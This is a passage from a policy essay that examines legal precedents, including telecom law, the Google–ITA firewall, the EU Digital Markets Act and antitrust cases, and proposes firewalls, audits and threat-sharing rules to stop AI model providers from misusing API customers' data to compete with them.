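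The best-known case involved Verizon. When a cable company won one of Verizon's telephone customers, it had to ask Verizon to transfer the customer's number. Verizon used these requests to find people who were about to leave, and offered them discounts and gift cards to stay. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered Verizon to stop, and a federal appeals court upheld the order the next year in *Verizon California v. FCC*.

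Verizon needed the requests to transfer customers' phone numbers, so a ban on collecting them would have made no sense. The misuse was also easy to prove, because customers received the offers by mail while their transfers were pending. If a model provider's product team read a developer's instructions before a design meeting, nobody outside the company would receive similar evidence.

Section 222 lets carriers use customer information to protect themselves, their users and other carriers from fraud and abuse. But this exception doesn't mention the rival carriers' information that subsection (b) protects. A similar law for AI would need an exception that clearly covers both kinds of information.

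Under another part of the section, a local telephone company may use aggregate data for purposes beyond providing the service only if it also offers the data to others on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If the same rule applied to model providers, a provider that used trends in API traffic to plan products would have to let developers see those trends too.

### Google's flight-search firewall

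The closest precedent for AI is probably Google's purchase of ITA Software. ITA made QPX, a program that worked out which flights were available and what they cost. Travel sites such as Kayak and Orbitz licensed it, much as developers now pay for access to a model. Google agreed to buy ITA for $700 million in 2010 and planned its own flight-search site. The Department of Justice alleged in *United States v. Google Inc. and ITA Software Inc.* (2011) that the purchase would let Google cut off rival travel sites or give them worse service, and would give it a reason to do so.

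Google settled and accepted a firewall. According to the complaint, a travel site could adjust more than a thousand settings in QPX. A site's choices showed how its product worked, as a developer's instructions to a model do today. The *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2011) barred employees who developed Google's flight search, or made day-to-day strategic decisions about it, from seeing these settings or the travel sites' confidential product plans. It made exceptions for a few approved ITA employees, for data used in quality checks, and for cases where the travel site agreed in writing.

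Google could use the travel sites' confidential information for a few purposes, including serving the site it came from, billing, forecasting capacity, complying with the law and improving QPX, its flight-pricing software. It could also study queries and errors to improve QPX, as long as it didn't extract any identifiable customer's settings or use them to improve its own flight-search site. This distinction would suit AI well. A provider could learn from its traffic that its model often numbers clauses wrongly, and fix the model for everyone, without letting its legal-product team study how one developer had worked around the fault.

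The judgment also let employees who had seen a travel site's secrets move to another team. Remembering the secrets didn't count as using them, provided the employee hadn't memorised them on purpose or set out to evade the rules. A stricter rule might have kept experienced people from moving anywhere useful. But an engineer could probably remember an instruction like "list the defined terms before editing any clause" without trying, so the same exception would leave a large gap in a firewall for prompts.

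The firewall did not cover anything Google learned from its web search business, so Google could still see which travel sites people searched for. The licensing duties lasted five years, but the duty to run a web page for travel sites' complaints lasted only about two years, because it could end two years after Google launched its flight search in September 2011.

### Europe's rule for gatekeepers

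Article 6(2) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) is the broadest of these rules now in force. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services, such as an app store or a search engine. A gatekeeper that competes with businesses on its service may not use "any data that is not publicly available" that they or their customers generate there. The rule explicitly covers aggregated data and anything the gatekeeper could infer from the businesses' activity. If it applied to an AI provider, it would cover data on the drafting application's growth as well as its prompts.

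Penalties under the law include fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published in April as part of a review of the law, reports that gatekeepers have restricted access to data, trained staff and started internal audits to comply. At one company, the legal team inspects a random sample of requests for data every week.

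The European Commission also says it has evidence that gatekeepers avoided problematic conduct because of its scrutiny, but it doesn't name the companies or say what they had planned. Its account of Article 6(2) mentions no fines. Outsiders can't tell from this account whether the rule is deterring breaches or breaches are hard to find.

### A neutrality rule for AI

Ramzanali and Rajan proposed in January 2026 that model providers should have to treat similar customers alike, as net neutrality rules once required of internet providers. Their sample bill would ban unjust or unreasonable discrimination in price, speed, access and reliability, including favouring the provider's own applications or companies it has invested in. Providers could still charge more for faster service, as long as similar customers could buy it on similar terms.

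Another clause bars a provider from using "nonpublic business information" it gets from a customer's app "for the purpose of competing" with that app. This is narrower than the European rule. It depends on the provider's purpose, which is hard to prove, and it is unclear whether it covers trends across thirty apps. But it has no minimum provider size, so it would apply to a small start-up that sold access to one model as well as to OpenAI.

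The bill's exceptions for misuse need redrafting. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* says the rule should leave room to address unlawful activity and security risks, but its sample text says only that nothing in the bill shall "require" a provider to protect against malicious, deceptive or illegal activity. Read literally, this excuses a provider that ignores fraud and doesn't clearly protect one that acts against it. A court would probably still let a provider ban a fraudster, since treating criminals differently from honest customers is hardly unjust discrimination, but a few extra words in the bill would settle the question.

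A separate exception lets providers refuse companies controlled by a foreign adversary. That would cover some of the Chinese companies accused of distillation, but not an American start-up that trained its own model on Claude's answers.

Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to act, because an FTC rule would be challenged in court and antitrust suits would have to proceed one provider at a time. They leave open which agency would enforce the law. An earlier bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products or using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. It lapsed without a Senate vote when that Congress ended in January 2023. In May 2026 Ramzanali and Wheeler were still urging Congress and the states to adopt neutrality rules, and they cited no pending bill that would do so.

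### What applies to model providers today

| Rule | Whose information it protects | Does it bind model providers? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 222(b) | Rival telephone carriers | No |
| Google and ITA firewall | Travel sites that licensed ITA's software | No |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(2) | Businesses that use a gatekeeper's designated service | Not for OpenAI's or Anthropic's APIs; Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds from about June 2027 |
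| AI neutrality proposal | Customers of any model provider | No, it isn't law |

Amazon and Microsoft became the first gatekeepers for cloud computing on 8 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Their duties start six months later. Foo (2026) reported in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft criticised the regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power.

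Article 6(2) also covers services provided together with a designated one, so it may apply to AI models sold through these clouds. If it does, Amazon couldn't use data from a developer's Bedrock traffic to build a competing legal tool. Oddly, the same developer wouldn't have this protection if it bought Claude directly from Anthropic, which already sells legal tools.

Ramzanali and Wheeler noted that the European Commission didn't extend the law to generative AI in its April review. The Commission said it would monitor whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, a category already in the law, and whether it should investigate adding AI as a new category. It also said that Article 6(2) may already apply when a gatekeeper uses business customers' data to compete with them in AI.

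Many of the businesses and other groups that answered its consultation wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules, and many others wanted new rules for AI. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers and their allies, said that AI was already competitive and that regulation would be premature.

A new category might not be enough to cover API providers. The usual test requires at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. Anthropic can count its developers but often can't count the people who use those developers' products. The large cloud companies told the Commission in 2023 that they didn't meet the thresholds, and the Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft only after a separate investigation that didn't depend on the thresholds.

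OpenAI faces new European duties under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). ChatGPT's search function will need risk assessments and independent audits, but these duties don't create a firewall for API customers.

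### When can a provider refuse to sell?

A developer that loses access to a model has little recourse under US antitrust law. The Sherman Act's rules against monopolisation apply only to companies that have monopoly power or come dangerously close to it, and courts rarely find such power in a company with less than half of a market. Even a monopolist can usually choose its customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken antitrust law by giving rivals poor service on its network, even though telephone law required Verizon to share it.

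The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen ended a joint ticket it had long sold with the owner of the fourth. It also refused to sell its rival tickets, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company, partly because it seemed willing to lose money to hurt its rival.

*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) shows how narrow the exception is. Microsoft gave software developers early access to some features of Windows 95 and then withdrew it, which hurt the makers of the word processor WordPerfect. An appeals court ruled for Microsoft because it found no evidence that the company had sacrificed short-term profits to harm competition.

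A coding start-up in Windsurf's position would have trouble meeting this test. Anthropic said its capacity was limited, so it could presumably sell the capacity Windsurf had been using to someone else and lose nothing. Refusal-to-deal claims are also about access, so one wouldn't apply to a provider that copied a customer's prompts while still serving that customer. That provider might instead face a claim for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets.

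### The customer who trains a rival model

Some information is hard to assign to either side of a firewall. Suppose the drafting application's traffic rises from 40,000 requests a day to 400,000, most of them for slightly different versions of the same clauses. The provider's software flags the account as possibly collecting answers to train a model.

A safety investigator may worry that the account is a front for a company that will copy the model without its safeguards. A sales manager will see a customer that pays $219,000 a year and may soon stop buying. The head of legal products may see a future competitor and roughly when it will launch.

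The provider could start by separating security reasons for acting from commercial ones. Fake identities, stolen keys and attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning are security matters whoever the customer is. A known customer that trains a small drafting model under its own name may be breaching its contract, but competing with the provider doesn't by itself make this dangerous. The provider may still want to enforce its terms, but it should do so through its lawyers and call it a commercial dispute.

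The firewall would then limit who gets what:

| Team | What it may receive | What it may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse investigators | The flag, account records and any text the contract lets them read | Stop or report misuse |
| Lawyers | The evidence needed to enforce the contract | Warn or suspend the customer, and answer an appeal |
| Billing and capacity planners | The account's volumes | Send bills and plan computing capacity |
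| Model researchers | A description of the attack without the customer's name or content | Improve the model and its safeguards |
| Sales, application and strategy teams | Notice of a suspension if they have to know, but not the reason | Answer the customer's questions |

The chief executive may oversee everyone in this table. In a serious case, the investigators may have to tell the chief executive that a customer is training a powerful model, and the chief executive will still know this at the next strategy meeting. The provider could require the investigators to record each briefing and limit it to what the safety decision requires. It could also let an independent board member or outside reviewer decide whether to suspend a direct competitor, which would keep some cases away from executives.

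An auditor could check the results as well. Suppose the provider flagged 200 customers for possible model training in a year, including 40 that competed with its own applications. If it suspended 20 of those 40 but only 16 of the other 160, it suspended competitors at five times the rate of other customers. There might be a good reason, such as stronger evidence against the competitors, but the provider should have to show it.

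### Making a firewall hold

A rule against product teams looking at customers' records won't do much if they can open the same database as the safety team. The software has to block product teams from those records and log every access with the person's name, team and reason. Someone outside the product teams then has to read the logs.

Random checks catch repeated misuse more reliably than a single theft. Suppose employees make 2,000 requests for customer data a week, ten of them improper, and a reviewer checks 100 at random. The reviewer has about a 40% chance of catching at least one improper request in any week, and over 99% across ten weeks. But if an employee makes only one improper request all year, the reviewer has a 5% chance of catching it. Because a single access can expose all 800 tokens of the drafting application's instructions, reviewers should check every access by anyone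 with ties to a competing product and use random samples for the rest.

The penalty also has to reflect the chance that the provider won't be caught. If a copied product is worth $40 million to the provider and the chance of being caught is 5%, a fine would have to exceed $800 million to make copying unprofitable on average. A smaller fine might be enough if former employees could report breaches safely, since their reports would raise the chance of being caught.

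Outside approval could help at the start. In the ITA case, Google had to submit its compliance plan to the Department of Justice. The department could reject the plan, inspect records, interview employees and ask for a list of employees who had seen travel sites' secrets and had other jobs. The auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire could do similar work, if their instructions cover commercial use of data as well as safety.

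Customers also need a way to get complaints about access resolved quickly. Under the ITA judgment, travel sites could seek arbitration only over fees, and the process could take nearly three months. A start-up given five days' notice of losing access might be out of business by then. A better rule would keep service running while a reviewer considered a commercial dispute, but let the provider suspend a suspected attacker immediately and justify it afterwards. The provider may not want to reveal how it detected the activity, so the reviewer would need permission to see evidence withheld from the customer.

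### What would it cost?

Firewalls can slow investigations. The engineers who built a provider's legal tool know what normal legal traffic looks like, and an investigator might want their help with a strange account. The investigator could describe the pattern without naming the customer, but the engineers would sometimes need more detail. Waiting for approval would also be dangerous during an attack, so the provider could let investigators open records first and explain why within a day, with a reviewer checking every such case later.

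A broad ban could also make products worse, because developers benefit when a provider studies errors and fixes its model. Madsen and Vellodi warn that a data ban can backfire, though this applies more to usage figures than to prompts. A sensible rule would therefore be strictest about prompts, files and unreleased features, and more flexible about aggregate usage, perhaps with a duty to share the figures, as in telephone law.

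The strongest argument against new rules is that developers can protect themselves by switching providers, splitting their traffic, running open models or asking for a contract that forbids competitive use. There is also no public proof that a model provider has copied a customer's product from API data, so lawmakers would be imposing burdens to prevent something that may be rare. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even if the leading provider changes every few months, each one has a great deal of power while it leads. A start-up that needs the best coding model now can't wait months for a competitor to catch up.

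Switching providers is a better answer to high prices and poor service than to misuse of data, because a developer that never learns of the copying has no reason to leave. A contractual promise has the same weakness unless someone checks it, but it would be an inexpensive first step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each ban their own competitive use of customer data in their standard terms and pay an auditor to test compliance. If one of them broke that promise, American regulators could treat it as deception under existing law.

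### Sharing warnings with rivals

Some attackers use several providers, so companies may need to share information about them, and a firewall inside one company doesn't control what it tells the others. This sharing can raise antitrust concerns. The law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, output or which customers to serve, and exchanging sensitive information can help them reach such an agreement.

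Sharing technical warnings carries little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an antitrust exemption for companies that share such information for cybersecurity purposes. The Act lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it for a short period. The exemption fits information about stolen API keys and hacking tools well, but it may not cover information about propaganda, biological research or the training of a rival model.

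The big providers already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced it in March 2025.

The rival-model case is much riskier. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal, and would have been even if the copying broke the law. If three providers that receive most API spending agreed to ban every customer suspected of training a model, their agreement would be similar. It might stop some distillation, but it could also shut out a new competitor.

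A safer arrangement would let providers share network addresses, payment patterns and attack methods, but not a customer's spending, prompts or product plans. Each provider would then investigate and decide for itself, and keep a record of what it sent and received. An auditor could use these records to check whether safety warnings repeatedly named start-ups that had just raised money, which might suggest competitive use.

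A current lawsuit may make companies more nervous about any such contact. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. An agreement to slow down would limit what the companies sell, which is much closer to antitrust law's central concern than a warning about a stolen key. The suit therefore has little bearing on sharing misuse reports, though a cautious lawyer may advise against both.

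The companies' leaders disagree about how much antitrust law limits their cooperation on safety. According to the same report, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

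For misuse reports, guidance seems better than an exemption. The Department of Justice already lets companies describe a plan and ask whether the department would sue over it. The providers could submit a list of the information they want to exchange, leaving out customers' commercial details. An exemption for "safety" in general would be harder to police, because it could also protect an agreement to keep a new rival from buying access.
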